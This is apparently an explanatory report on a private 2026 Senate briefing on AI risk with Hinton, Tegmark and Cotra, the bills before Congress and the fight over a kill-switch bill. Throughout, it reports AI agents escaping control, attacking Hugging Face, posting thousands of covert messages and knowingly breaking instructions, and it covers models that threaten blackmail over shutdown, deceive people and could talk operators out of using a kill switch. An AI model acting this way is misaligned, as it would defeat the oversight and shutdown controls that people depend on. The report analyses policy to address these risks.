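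Congress also has reasons not to act quickly on any bill. Researchers disagree about how to test for the most serious dangers, and companies know far more about their models than regulators do. A law written in a few weeks might require paperwork that doesn't address those dangers. Tillis's plan to let the industry draft the rules and have Congress enforce them later is a serious answer to that problem, but it would take time and give the regulated companies a lot of influence.

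The argument about China is weak against most of the bills, because only the Sanders–Casar proposal would halt the industry. Reporting a serious incident within three days, or letting government scientists test a model, might slow a company slightly but would not put a rival ahead. Johnson did not explain why the government should not require at least these steps. Trump's point about existing powers is a better objection to these modest bills. But the power to punish a company after a disaster is different from a duty to prevent one, and LawAI complained that the existing powers did not suit the technology or respect the companies' right to a fair process.

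### Why a vote before the election looked unlikely

The most obvious obstacle to passing an AI bill was the lack of time. The House was about to leave until after the election on 3 November, and Johnson had signalled that it would not act on AI before it left. Rozen reported that the Senate expected to sit for three weeks before the election. Passing a bill normally takes a markup, time on the Senate floor and a vote in each chamber on the same text. Cruz had cancelled a markup before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety, and by mid-September he had said only that another was possible.

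The Senate can skip most of these steps by unanimous consent, which passes a measure without a vote unless a senator objects. This works for uncontroversial bills, but Cantwell's opposition to weak preemption was enough to suggest that the Thune–Klobuchar bill was controversial. Most legislation needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so Republicans could not pass a bill without Democratic support. If Trump vetoed it, supporters would need two-thirds of the votes in each chamber to override him.

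Many Republicans and the White House wanted a deal that would override state laws. Most of the Democrats involved would accept that only in exchange for strong federal standards, which Trump and Johnson objected to. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported on 11 September that the senators disagreed over how far the bill should go, a day after Semafor had described it as gaining momentum. Gold still considered the bill the most likely route to a law that year. Democrats who hoped to win the House in November had another reason to wait, since they could expect better terms in January.

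Some evidence suggested that Congress might move faster than usual. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (2026) reported that dozens of lawmakers in both parties were promoting proposals. Solender noted that Congress had passed major bipartisan laws after recent crises, including the first significant gun-safety law in decades. Those laws had the backing of the president and of party leaders willing to hold votes, but the AI bills had neither. On the morning of the briefing, Everett and Gold's *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (2026) reported that the window for action before the election was "essentially shut", though a few senators were still trying.

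## How Sanders organised the briefing, who spoke and who attended

In September, Sanders invited colleagues to a meeting, as any senator can, but he could not advance any of the AI bills himself. Committee chairs decide which hearings to hold, and in 2026 all the Senate's chairs were Republicans. Sanders was the senior minority member of the health and labour committee and had no seat on the Commerce Committee, where Cruz would take up the main Senate bill.

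### The invitation

Sanders announced the briefing in a Dear Colleague letter to fellow members of Congress. Axios obtained the letter and reported its contents on 9 September. The briefing was scheduled for 4 to 5 p.m. on Wednesday 16 September on Capitol Hill. Axios described it as bipartisan, meaning Sanders wanted senators from both parties to attend.

He wrote that AI had been getting enormous attention "for obvious reasons", and pointed to Coxon's resignation post. He said "Congress needs SERIOUS discussions about this issue", so he planned to bring in prominent experts to talk about "this recent incident" and AI's "extraordinary dangers" for humanity.

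It is unclear which incident he meant. In Axios's account the phrase follows the mention of Coxon, which suggests the resignation. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* took it to mean the behaviour of OpenAI's agents since July. The speakers fit the second reading better, because one had investigated the agents and none had worked with Coxon's team at Anthropic. Either way, the letter must have been written quickly, since Coxon had posted only on 8 September. Sanders may already have been planning the event and used the resignation as the occasion for it.

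In the passages of the letter that Axios quoted, Sanders did not ask his colleagues to support a pause or the bill he had announced with Casar. That was sensible if he wanted Republicans to attend. Still, every senator who got the letter knew his position, and The Next Web expected the briefing to cover a pause.

### Private briefings and committee hearings

The event was a private briefing, although Common Dreams called it a "hearing". A committee holds a hearing under Senate rules, normally in public and with advance notice. Witnesses submit written statements, the minority party can call its own witnesses, and senators from both sides ask questions on the record. The committee can also subpoena reluctant witnesses. At a private briefing, the host picks the speakers, senators attend if they like, and outsiders rely on what the participants choose to repeat afterwards.

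People outside the room cannot check what Hinton, Tegmark and Cotra told senators on 16 September, but a Senate hearing on AI two weeks later produced a much fuller public record. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, testified on 30 September to the subcommittee that Hawley chairs. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) links to a video recording and his full written statement, so anyone can hold him to his estimate that AI companies have about a 50% chance of automating their own research by the end of 2028.

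Privacy also lets senators admit that they do not understand something and gives them less reason to make speeches. Privacy probably mattered more to Republicans, because Trump had called the fear of AI a hoax two days earlier. A Republican could listen to Hinton for an hour without appearing on video beside Sanders. Sanders did not give these reasons in the quoted parts of his letter, but he had held his earlier AI events in public, so the change of format was probably deliberate.

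The briefing was private, but it was not a classified briefing, in which officials can share secret intelligence with senators. Sanders's speakers came from outside government, and meeting in private would not have released Cotra from any duty of confidentiality she owed OpenAI.

The main drawback of holding the briefing in private was reduced accountability. If a speaker exaggerated, no critic could correct the record, and voters could not tell which senators had heard the warning and then done nothing. Democrats had made a similar complaint about the AI industry that year. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declined to testify at a public Senate hearing on AI on 11 June and then had a private dinner with Republican senators. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO’s Private Dinner with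 Republican Senators* that Huang could not find "even an hour to answer questions from Congress in public".

Her complaint applies only partly to Sanders's briefing. Huang runs a company whose sales depend on government decisions, and he had turned down a public invitation, whereas Hinton and Tegmark had been making their case in public for years. The public therefore lost less by missing an hour with them, although it did not hear the senators' questions or the answers.

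### The three speakers

Sanders described the speakers only as leading experts, so the reasons for choosing each of them can only be inferred from their records. No one from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was on the list of speakers.

Hinton was an obvious choice because even senators who followed no other AI researcher might know his name. Common Dreams reported that he had also argued repeatedly that it was a dangerous mistake to rely on profit-driven companies to regulate themselves. Speaker Johnson had recommended self-regulation the day before the briefing.

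Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats to humanity's survival. In 2023 the institute published an open letter asking for a six-month halt to training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed it, but the leading companies did not pause.

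Tegmark had also briefed senators in autumn 2023, as one of 23 experts at a closed Senate forum, and complained at the time that lawmakers were moving too slowly on existential risks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Organizer of AI 'pause' letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough*. *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Tegmark wanted an "FDA for AI". The FDA, a federal agency, decides whether new drugs are safe and effective enough to sell, so the comparison implies that companies would need approval before releasing a model.

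Ajeya Cotra was less famous than Hinton and Tegmark, who could explain why AI systems might escape control, but she had the most direct evidence. She had spent days at OpenAI's offices studying agents that had escaped control. In a 2022 analysis she argued that unchecked AI development would probably lead to a "full-blown AI takeover". A year later she estimated a roughly 50% chance that AI would be making most important economic and societal decisions by around 2040.

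METR, which published the investigation she worked on, had identified the danger shortly before the breach. In the spring it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

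Some senators already had questions that Cotra was well placed to answer. In a letter on 9 September, Blumenthal asked OpenAI whether it had withheld any information from the METR and Redwood investigators, and how it had missed nearly 20,000 covert messages that its agents had posted on public websites over several weeks. OpenAI had until 24 September to reply, so the briefing gave Blumenthal a chance to ask Cotra, one of the investigators, the first question eight days before the deadline. Whether he attended is not public.

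The Next Web wrote that senators would hear from "three people with no direct stake" in how the rules were written. That is fair if it means a commercial stake, but it makes the panel sound more neutral than it was. Tegmark was a campaigner whose institute was lobbying Senate leaders on preemption. All three speakers believed that AI might escape human control, so a senator who doubted it would have had to argue the point without support from the panel.

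Another quiet gathering of lawmakers had featured a broader group of speakers. According to an account posted by Representative Min's office, Robert Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told the lawmakers, "I don't think it's going to kill us." He still wanted the government to spend serious money on AI safety research, because researchers needed to know much more about how the models work. Including someone like Atkinson would have made Sanders's briefing more useful to undecided senators, who could have seen which claims stood up to challenge. The best defence of Sanders's choice is that AI companies already had plenty of access to Congress and didn't need time at his briefing.

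An hour was also very short. It was enough time for a warning, but hardly enough to work through the differences between five legislative proposals. If three speakers took ten minutes each, half an hour would be left for all the senators' questions.

### Sanders's earlier events

Sanders had been holding public discussions about AI for almost a year before the briefing. On 18 November 2025 he spoke with Hinton in Gaston Hall at Georgetown University in Washington. The university's politics institute hosted the event as part of its tenth anniversary, according to The Georgetown Voice's *Do you think that is what Mr. Musk and Mr. Bezos had* (2025).

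Hinton explained there why an AI agent might resist control even if its makers gave it a harmless goal. He argued that an agent that can set its own intermediate goals will soon find that it has to keep existing to achieve anything, and that more control helps with almost any task. According to the student newspaper The Hoya, he compared this to politicians who start out wanting to do good and then discover that they need more power to do it. Sanders had therefore heard the core of Hinton's argument ten months before the Senate briefing.

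In February 2026 Sanders spent part of a Senate recess in California meeting AI industry leaders. VTDigger (2026) reported that he was particularly interested in how AI would affect workers and the economy. On the same trip he held a student event at Stanford University with Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called "Who Controls the Future of AI: Oligarchs or the People?"

By April Sanders was talking mainly about human survival. On 29 April he hosted a panel of four scientists at the Capitol, including Tegmark and researchers from China, and streamed it live for about 75 minutes. He said the world's richest and most powerful people were building "a runaway train with no brakes", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*. All four panellists agreed that warnings like Hinton's 10–20% estimate were not overstated, and Tegmark's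 own figure was higher. Their agreement is weak evidence that the estimate is right, because Sanders chose the panel.

The Chinese guests drew most of the criticism. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen objected to them. Fox News quoted a critic named Harrigan, who pointed out that China had just blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI company Manus and stopped its founders from leaving the country. He was asking, in effect, why Americans should consult a country that guards its own AI so closely. Sanders replied that if Trump could meet President Xi Jinping, American scientists could meet Chinese ones to discuss working together (Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026)).

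Sanders had a reasonable case, because scientists from both the US and China would have to help design any verifiable AI agreement. But the argument over the guests distracted from the warning. None of the three speakers he announced in September worked in China.

On 15 September, the day before the briefing, Sanders was due to speak at the Pro-Human AI Assembly in Washington, as was Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser. Both were there to press for limits on AI, according to CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon talk*. The assembly was a public conference separate from the Senate briefing, though news coverage sometimes conflated the two. Bannon's presence made it somewhat easier politically for Republican senators to take the issue seriously.

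### The closed sessions of 2023

Sanders exaggerated when he said in April that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat from AI. NewsNation's *US Congress has briefing to discuss risks, benefits of AI* reported that senators received a classified briefing on AI in 2023. Later that year they attended a series of closed meetings called the AI Insight Forums, which Chuck Schumer of New York, then the Democratic majority leader, organised with one Democratic and two Republican colleagues.

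The first forum, on 13 September 2023, drew more than 60 senators, and the guests included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023) described a private discussion that lasted far longer than the hour Sanders planned. *The U.S. government is getting serious about understanding A.I* (Lazzaro, 2023) criticised the organisers for limiting who could take part.

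Later forums covered many of the topics that Sanders wanted to discuss. Tegmark attended the second. One of the last two, on 6 December 2023, dealt with "doomsday scenarios", and Schumer and his three colleagues told reporters afterwards how much they had learned. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, said the group had "five or six" bills in mind but would not name them (Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023)). By September 2026 Congress still had not passed a law regulating frontier models.

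Schumer's earlier forums were closed, as Sanders's briefing was, although The Next Web suggested that the briefing would put less pressure on senators to perform for the cameras. The events differed mainly in their guests and host. Schumer had invited the executives whom Congress might regulate, and as majority leader he controlled the Senate's schedule. Sanders invited critics of the industry and had no such control, so he had much less power to get senators to attend.

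### Who attended

Sanders invited senators from both parties to the briefing and, as the host, presumably attended himself. No attendance list or head count is public, and published accounts do not establish which other senators came or how they divided by party.

The evidence is better for the speakers. Fourlis (2026) reports in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, for the Greek edition of HuffPost, that Hinton was at the closed meeting on 16 September and gave his warning about the time left as he came out. Fox Business interviewed Tegmark about the mood in Washington after the briefing. The evidence for Cotra is mainly the advance announcement, although nothing suggests that she dropped out.

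Cirrone still called it a "bipartisan Senate briefing" in an article three days after the event. Republicans may have attended, or the article may have repeated the description used beforehand. The summary of Fourlis's article mentions Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, as an opponent of requiring shutdown mechanisms in advanced models, but this does not show that he attended the briefing.

It is also unclear whether any House members attended, and no published account names one who did. Axios described the letter as addressed to senators. LaCasse wrote more loosely of a session with "fellow lawmakers", and the summary of Fourlis's article refers to "members of Congress", which covers both chambers. House members were in Washington that week and Sanders was working closely with one of them, Casar, so some could easily have joined.

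## What Hinton told lawmakers and why he gave them about a year

As he left the briefing, Hinton warned that Congress had "maybe a year", according to Fourlis. NBC News reported the warning the same day. It is not clear whether he also gave lawmakers a figure during the briefing.

The fullest account, *안전장치 시한 고작 1년?* (이, 2026), is in Korean and draws on a report by the news agency Yonhap, which had relayed NBC's. According to 이, Hinton said that Congress probably had about a year, and not much longer, to put safeguards in place. He said AI had reached the stage of designing better AI, which he called recursive self-improvement, and that things would get out of control unless people did something. Because his remarks were translated from English into Korean, the account is a good guide to what he meant but not to his exact words.

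이 also writes that Hinton gave his view to members of both chambers at the briefing itself. This slightly strengthens the case that some House members attended, although 이 names none. It also suggests that lawmakers heard much the same argument in private, but all the remarks 이 quotes are from after the briefing.

Hinton called the Hugging Face breach a small Chernobyl, presumably meaning that it was an early accident that should change how people see the technology. The breach hurt nobody, whereas the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant killed people and spread radiation across Europe.

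### What the year measures

Hinton's year is the time left to set rules before AI development escapes human control. He was not forecasting that AI will cause a catastrophe within a year, just as a doctor who tells a patient to have an operation within a year is not predicting that the patient will die in that time.

Some news outlets missed this distinction. The Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi, in *AI-യെ നിയന്ത്രണ വിധേയമാക്കണോ?* (2026), reported Hinton's warning as being that AI could bypass human control within a year. In Turkey, Demirel (2026) stayed closer to the original in *Nobel ödüllü Hinton'dan yapay zekâ için bir yıllık uyarı*, writing that time was running short to put safety measures in place before a loss of control.

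The mistake is understandable, because a deadline for preventing something implies a view about when it might happen. If Congress had only about a year, Hinton must have thought that AI development could be close to the point of no return by late 2027, but he did not say how soon serious harm would follow.

Hinton's year was his estimate of how long lawmakers had to act. Four days earlier, Amodei had given similar numbers for other things. He forecast danger in 6 to 12 months and said a slowdown could provide a year or two for research.

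It is also unclear whether Hinton meant that Congress had a year to pass a law or a year to have companies following one. The FRONTIER Act's main duties would take a year or more to start, so if he meant the second, Congress had almost no time left, except for measures without a waiting period, such as the bill's emergency powers.

### The argument from recursive self-improvement

Hinton gave only the outline of his argument after the briefing, but he had explained most of the rest in public over the previous year. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

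1. AI systems have begun to design better AI systems. Hinton said this on 16 September.
2. Each generation helps its makers produce the next one sooner, so progress speeds up. The term "recursive self-improvement" implies this, but his reported remarks do not spell it out.
3. The systems become smarter than people and better at escaping control. Hinton said in early August that he expected to see "more and more complex intentions" as AI got smarter, according to Egan, in *Godfather of AI*.
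4. The systems resist correction, because they cannot achieve their goals if somebody switches them off. Hinton had made this argument beside Sanders at Georgetown in 2025.
5. People therefore have to put safeguards in place before AI reaches that stage. This step is a reconstruction, although Hinton came close to it in August when he said that people might manage to make AI benevolent "because we're still in control".
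6. About a year remains in which to do it. Hinton said this on 16 September, but his reported remarks do not explain how he arrived at the figure.

Under this argument, people could lose control of AI gradually, without a sudden rebellion. Kokotajlo described such a process in his Senate testimony two weeks later. He said people at AI companies were now like managers with AI employees, but once AI did all the research, they would be more like the board of directors of a company staffed entirely by AIs. They would rely on AI-written explanations to understand what was happening, while everything moved faster and faster. He expected the groups of agents doing this work to be hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face.

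In this situation people might still have the formal power to stop the work, but they would no longer know when to use it. A regulator who arrived after the change would depend on the same AI-written explanations as the company, which helps explain why Hinton insists on acting early.

There is some evidence that AI systems resist correction, mostly from tests. Wood reports that Hinton told Australian radio, "We've seen them threatening to blackmail people if they're turned off." Egan reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, announced in August that Anthropic's most advanced model had, unprompted, used fake identities to deceive real people and tried to plant malicious code. These results show that models can deceive and threaten people in pursuit of a goal, but not how often they would do so in ordinary use or whether better training could remove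 the behaviour.

Hinton's claim that people cannot control something much smarter than themselves is harder to test. mindrevolution's *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* quotes an interview in which he asked the journalist Alex Kantrowitz for examples of something controlling a much smarter thing. Kantrowitz said there were none. The lack of examples is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't prove the claim, because people have never before built the smarter thing themselves. They can test an AI system before they release it. They also have some influence over its goals, and Hinton bases his own hopes on that influence.

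### Kill switches

In 이's account, Hinton does not name a bill or say what a law should contain. In an automatically generated summary attached to Fourlis's article, he proposes a law to build shutdown mechanisms into advanced models, and Senator Rand Paul objects.

This is probably a mix-up. Paul had objected that week to a kill-switch bill from John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, and the website carries a warning that its automatic summaries may contain errors. Hinton also told CNN that week that a kill switch would not hold up in the long run, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026).

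The evidence that Hinton proposed a kill switch is so poor that there may be nothing to reconcile. Even if he did propose one, the two positions would be compatible, because someone can support a kill switch for the models of 2026 and still expect it to fail against much smarter ones. The words "in the long run" are consistent with that reading.

Hinton had explained his doubts at Georgetown in November 2025, when he said that AI systems would become much more persuasive than people and would talk the person in charge of the switch out of using it, The Hoya reported. On the day of the briefing, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, told the news agency AFP that AI agents could become better at persuading people to act in ways that served the AI and not everybody else.

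A kill switch also depends on someone noticing the problem in time. A switch at the developer's data centre would not stop a copy of the model running on someone else's computers, and a company in a close race might hesitate to shut down its best model because of an ambiguous alarm.

Kill switches can still be useful in the meantime. The attack on Hugging Face lasted several days, so a reliable automatic shutdown could have cut it short. Altman said OpenAI was developing its own automatic shut-off systems, according to The News International. The danger is that Congress passes a kill-switch law, considers the problem solved and does nothing about the smarter systems that worry Hinton.

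### What he wanted instead

Hinton's preferred solution is to make AI systems that do not want to harm people. In August he told reporters at Ai4, an AI conference in Las Vegas, that people could not expect to keep control of AI systems "in the simple way of just outthinking them". He said developers had to find a way to make them "care about us more than they care about themselves". Egan writes that Hinton has compared this to building in maternal instincts. A baby gets what it needs from a far more capable adult because the adult cares about it.

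Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist who helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", took a similar view at the same conference. He called the agents behind the summer's break-ins amoral rather than evil, and said they had not known that they were cheating. But according to Axios, evidence published later in August showed that the agents had acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions.

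That finding supports Hinton's emphasis on what AI systems want. At least some of the agents understood the rules and broke them anyway, so OpenAI could not have fixed the problem just by writing clearer rules.

Congress cannot usefully order companies to build benevolent AI, though, because nobody knows how to do it or how to check that an attempt has worked. A model that behaved well in every test might be benevolent, or it might have learned what testers like to see.

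Congress could instead forbid companies to build the most dangerous systems until they can show that they know how to control them. Hinton's remark that it would be foolish to build a superintelligence before then suggests this approach. The Sanders–Casar proposal is similar, but their summary described a permanent ban on superintelligence, whereas Hinton's objection would lapse if somebody solved the control problem. The FRONTIER Act is milder because it would let development continue while the verifiers did their work.

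Bengio told AFP that preventing a disaster would take strong international regulation by bodies like those that control nuclear weapons. If Hinton's deadline was right, governments would have about a year to negotiate an agreement and a way of verifying it, which would be very hard.

### Evidence for a short deadline

The best evidence for Hinton's urgency is that AI companies were already using AI for much of their programming. Kokotajlo testified that AIs wrote almost all the code at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and that these companies were starting to train AIs to do the whole research process. Amodei and Hubinger, who worked at Anthropic, had described the resulting acceleration, although outsiders could not check how much of it was due to AI.

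Hinton had been following a more measurable trend, the length of the tasks AI could do. On CNN on 28 December 2025, he said this length doubled about every seven months, according to *A Stark Warning* (Alleyne, 2025). At that rate, it grows about 3.3-fold in a year (2^(12/7)). If models could do a day's programming in September 2026, they could do more than three days' worth by the following September.

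That would be fast progress, but the trend does not show when people would lose control, because there is no known task length at which an AI system becomes impossible to supervise. The calculation also assumes that the rate stays the same, but recursive self-improvement would be expected to raise it.

Programming is also only part of AI research. Researchers have to choose which experiments to run, wait for them to finish on expensive computers and work out what the results mean. If programming takes up half the time on a project, AI that did all of it instantly would only double the project's speed. Larger gains would require AI to take over or speed up the rest of the work too.

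Kokotajlo estimated about a 50% chance of that larger step by the end of 2028. He did not say how that probability was distributed, but as an illustration, spreading it evenly over the 27 months after his testimony puts about 22% in the first year. This shows that his view and Hinton's are closer than they look. A roughly one-in-five chance of reaching such a dangerous stage within a year would be a strong reason to have rules ready by then.

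Still, Kokotajlo's estimate does not support the idea that at most a little over a year was left. By his numbers, there was an even chance that AI research would not yet be automated at the end of 2028, and automating it would only begin the process Hinton feared.

### Hinton's earlier forecasts

Hinton's previous public forecasts had mostly looked much further ahead:

- In December 2025 he said that AI had progressed "faster than I thought", as Baab (2025), in *The 'godfather of AI' says the AI jobs wipeout is just beginning*, reported. His prediction for 2026 was that AI would be able to replace workers in many more jobs.
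- In late May 2026 he spoke at the Sana AI Summit in New York, an event Fortune (2026) covered. He expected AI to surpass the best mathematicians within a decade and to reach Einstein's level within 20 years, according to an unsigned summary by Puresource News.
- In early August he told CNN that "nobody really has a clue" what AI would be like in ten years.
- On 14 September he said that most experts expected AI to exceed human intelligence within a decade.

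These statements are consistent with the one-year figure because they are about how capable AI will become, while the figure is about how long lawmakers have to act. AI systems can be hard to control without outdoing Einstein. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were far from superintelligent, and OpenAI still lost control of them.

Still, going from decades in May to a year in September is a big change in emphasis. Hinton had good reasons to become more worried between those months, including the July breach and the statements from Anthropic's staff. He may also have chosen a short deadline because he was talking about politicians, who tend to put off problems that seem far away. The reported remarks do not show which mattered more.

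### Objections to the figure

On a panel with Hinton at Ai4, Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who runs the AI company World Labs, objected to "doomerism" and "fear-mongering", and also to "total utopian talk". She sees AI as a powerful tool that does harm when people misuse it.

Li was speaking six weeks before Hinton gave the one-year figure, so she was not responding to it. Her view would still undermine it, because a tool does not escape from its user. But nobody at OpenAI used the agents to attack Hugging Face. People had given them a task, and the agents chose the attack as a way of doing it. OpenAI was careless, but calling the agents a badly used tool leaves out that choice, which is what worried Hinton.

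Another common criticism is that talk of doom hypes the AI industry, and that people should concentrate on the harm AI does on a human scale. Axios reported this view when Sanders announced his plan to ban superintelligence. It is a weak criticism of Hinton's motives, since he left Google to speak freely. He also said at Ai4 that firms investing in AI had a vested interest in telling people that it would not go rogue or cause mass unemployment.

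The point about priorities is more serious. Congress has limited time, and a law about superintelligence does little for someone who loses a job to AI next year. But if Hinton is even roughly right about the deadline, the order matters, because Congress can deal with unemployment later and may not be able to regain control of AI once people have lost it.

A better objection to the figure is that Hinton himself is uncertain about the odds of disaster and the course of AI. Someone that uncertain can reasonably say that the time to act might be as short as a year. His further claim that it won't be much longer is much harder to justify, because he would have to know that progress won't run into an obstacle.

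The deadline also rests on the assumption that control is all or nothing. If people lose control gradually, rules that arrive in two or three years could still do a lot of good, though less than rules in 2027. Semafor reported, however, that Christiano no longer found the prospect of gradual progress reassuring and was joining the safety team at OpenAI's nonprofit to reduce the risk.

A specific deadline can also damage the credibility of the person who sets it. If people still control AI after September 2027, opponents of regulation will quote "maybe a year" against Hinton, even though he never predicted a catastrophe by that date.

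## How lawmakers responded in the two weeks after the briefing

Few senators, if any, answered Hinton's warning directly in the two weeks after the briefing. Those who spoke about AI mostly argued over whether Congress should pass a law soon and who was preventing it. This was probably partly because the briefing was private, so senators who attended did not have to say so.

The fullest public argument was between two Republicans, who debated a kill switch on the Senate floor on the day of the briefing.

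### Tegmark and Warren on the mood in Congress

Max Tegmark gave the most direct account of lawmakers' reaction. On 19 September, Cirrone reported Tegmark as saying that concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington and that lawmakers were taking the risks more seriously.

Tegmark had just briefed senators himself, and his institute was lobbying Senate leaders that week, so he had an interest in showing that the campaign was working. The senators he met were also probably more worried about AI than those who stayed away. Still, he doesn't always report good news. In 2023 he complained that lawmakers were moving too slowly.

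He was probably right about the mood, but it had started to change before Hinton spoke. Earlier on 16 September, McDaniel (2026) wrote in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI but might take some time to do it.

Tegmark also called for an "FDA for AI", which would go further than most bills in Congress because companies would have to prove their products were safe. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a company could release a model unless the Commerce Department found an imminent catastrophic risk and ordered it to stop.

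A drug company has to apply to the FDA even before it first tests a new drug on people. A similar rule for AI might have covered OpenAI's July test, which mostly involved a model the company had not released. The comparison is imperfect because drug regulators have decades of experience with clinical trials, while AI researchers still disagree about how to test for the most serious dangers.

Elizabeth Warren, the Massachusetts Democrat, blamed Trump for the lack of progress, saying his position that AI was not a problem was holding back Republican action (Miller, 2026, *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI 'kill switch'*, Fox News, 17 September).

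Kennedy, a Republican, gave her view some support. "There's no appetite in my caucus to do anything," he told Miller, although he did not blame Trump in the remarks Miller quoted. But Trump had not stopped every Republican. Hawley asked for a vote on his testing bill the day after Trump called the danger a hoax, and Cruz said the same day that his committee was working hard on a possible markup.

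### Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act

Kennedy's bill was newer than the five proposals members had been discussing on the eve of the briefing. He said it would require anyone who wanted to sell an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch. The developer would decide when to use the switch, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The Lieu–Moran bill in the House, by contrast, would let the government order a shutdown, as Rep. Lieu's office had explained.

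Accounts differed on which models the bill covered. Kennedy spoke of "advanced" models, but *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*, a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, described a requirement for superintelligent ones. A rule for advanced models could apply to products already on sale, while one for superintelligent models might not cover anything yet.

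Kennedy argued that a small safeguard was all Congress could manage for now. He told Everett and Gold that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the election, and probably until the new Congress starts in January. He said on the Senate floor that "we are not going to get up off our ice-cold lazy butts" and deal with AI soon (Politico, quoted in Mark, 2026, *AI kill switch bill is dead*).

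Kennedy nonetheless said the risk was real. He warned that, in the worst case, recursive self-improvement could take a model beyond effective human control, and he compared such a model to the Terminator. His warning was close to Hinton's argument. Kennedy did not claim to have all the answers and said he wanted to balance innovation with public safety.

His strongest argument is that senators can support a kill switch without agreeing on how likely a disaster is. Companies could still train their models as they chose, and the requirement should cost them fairly little if they never need the switch. Leaving the shutdown decision to the companies also answers the objection that an administration could use that power to punish a firm it disliked.

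But company control is also a weakness, because under Kennedy's bill, as he described it, no one else could decide to shut down a company's best model if the company hesitated.

The bill may also have missed the models most likely to cause the problem Kennedy was worried about. He described a condition for selling a model. If the text matched that description, it might not have covered unreleased models like the one behind most of the July activity. Recursive self-improvement would also begin with models that companies use internally.

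### Paul's objection

Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, so a single objection was enough to stop it. He had told Everett and Gold that he was not sure whether anyone would object.

Paul objected that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements, and warned that acting hastily could kill innovation. He was especially concerned that an open-ended rule would reach far beyond the companies Kennedy had in mind. He mentioned search engines and asked whether doctors would have to "build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis".

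Paul made a good point about procedure. He told reporters on 17 September that regulating a whole industry in a single day on the Senate floor would be "crazy", according to Miller. He wanted to hear from people in the industry first and to debate how regulation should work. Stanciuc (2026) had reported on 15 September, in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, that Kennedy planned to introduce the bill the next day. If Kennedy did, he was asking the Senate to pass it on the day he introduced it, with no hearing, no markup and little time to look for mistakes.

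His example of the doctors is weaker because a careful definition could deal with it. For instance, ordinary prescription software would fall far below the FRONTIER Act's threshold for training computation.

A better example is the software that many companies build on frontier models run by OpenAI or Anthropic. If the developer shut down its model in an emergency, a hospital's software could stop working immediately, even though the hospital had done nothing wrong. Kill switches may still be a good idea, but a well-written law would have to say what happens to the people who rely on the model. A committee could have worked on that problem, but a senator facing a unanimous consent request could only accept the bill or block it.

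Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, had asked for a bipartisan select committee the week before, so Paul's proposal might have found support in both parties.

Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only cause more delay. His view had some support, since senators had spent much of autumn 2023 studying AI in Schumer's forums and Congress had still not passed a law on frontier models. If Hinton's deadline was right, a year-long study would also use up all the remaining time. But because he refused, Kennedy had neither a law nor a committee at the end of the day.

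### What the objection decided

Paul's objection only stopped the Senate from passing the bill that day, but some headlines made it sound more final. Touchberry's was *John Kennedy's AI 'kill switch' bill killed by Rand Paul* (2026), and Mark's described the bill as dead. *Rand Paul Blocks Kennedy's AI 'Kill Switch' Bill in Senate* (News Facts Network, 2026) more accurately noted that Kennedy could still pursue the proposal through a committee and the normal legislative process.

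The episode also shows little about how much support the bill had. The Senate did not vote, so the other 98 senators did not have to take a position. Once Paul had objected, anyone else who disliked the bill could stay silent. Kennedy's comment about his caucus suggests that others in it also opposed the bill, but he had just lost and may have exaggerated the opposition.

Even if Paul had let the bill through, it would probably not have become law before the election. The House would also have had to pass it, and Speaker Johnson was sending members home that week.

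### Whether Paul was replying to Hinton

The argument almost certainly had nothing to do with Hinton's remarks, because Kennedy had made his plan public before the briefing. Stanciuc reported it the day before, when Sanders's briefing was also public knowledge. The times on 16 September itself, in Washington time, were as follows:

- At 4:54 a.m., Everett and Gold reported that Kennedy would ask for unanimous consent that day.
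- From 4 to 5 p.m., Sanders was due to hold the briefing that Curi (2026), in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*, had reported a week earlier. Fourlis places Hinton's warning as he left it.
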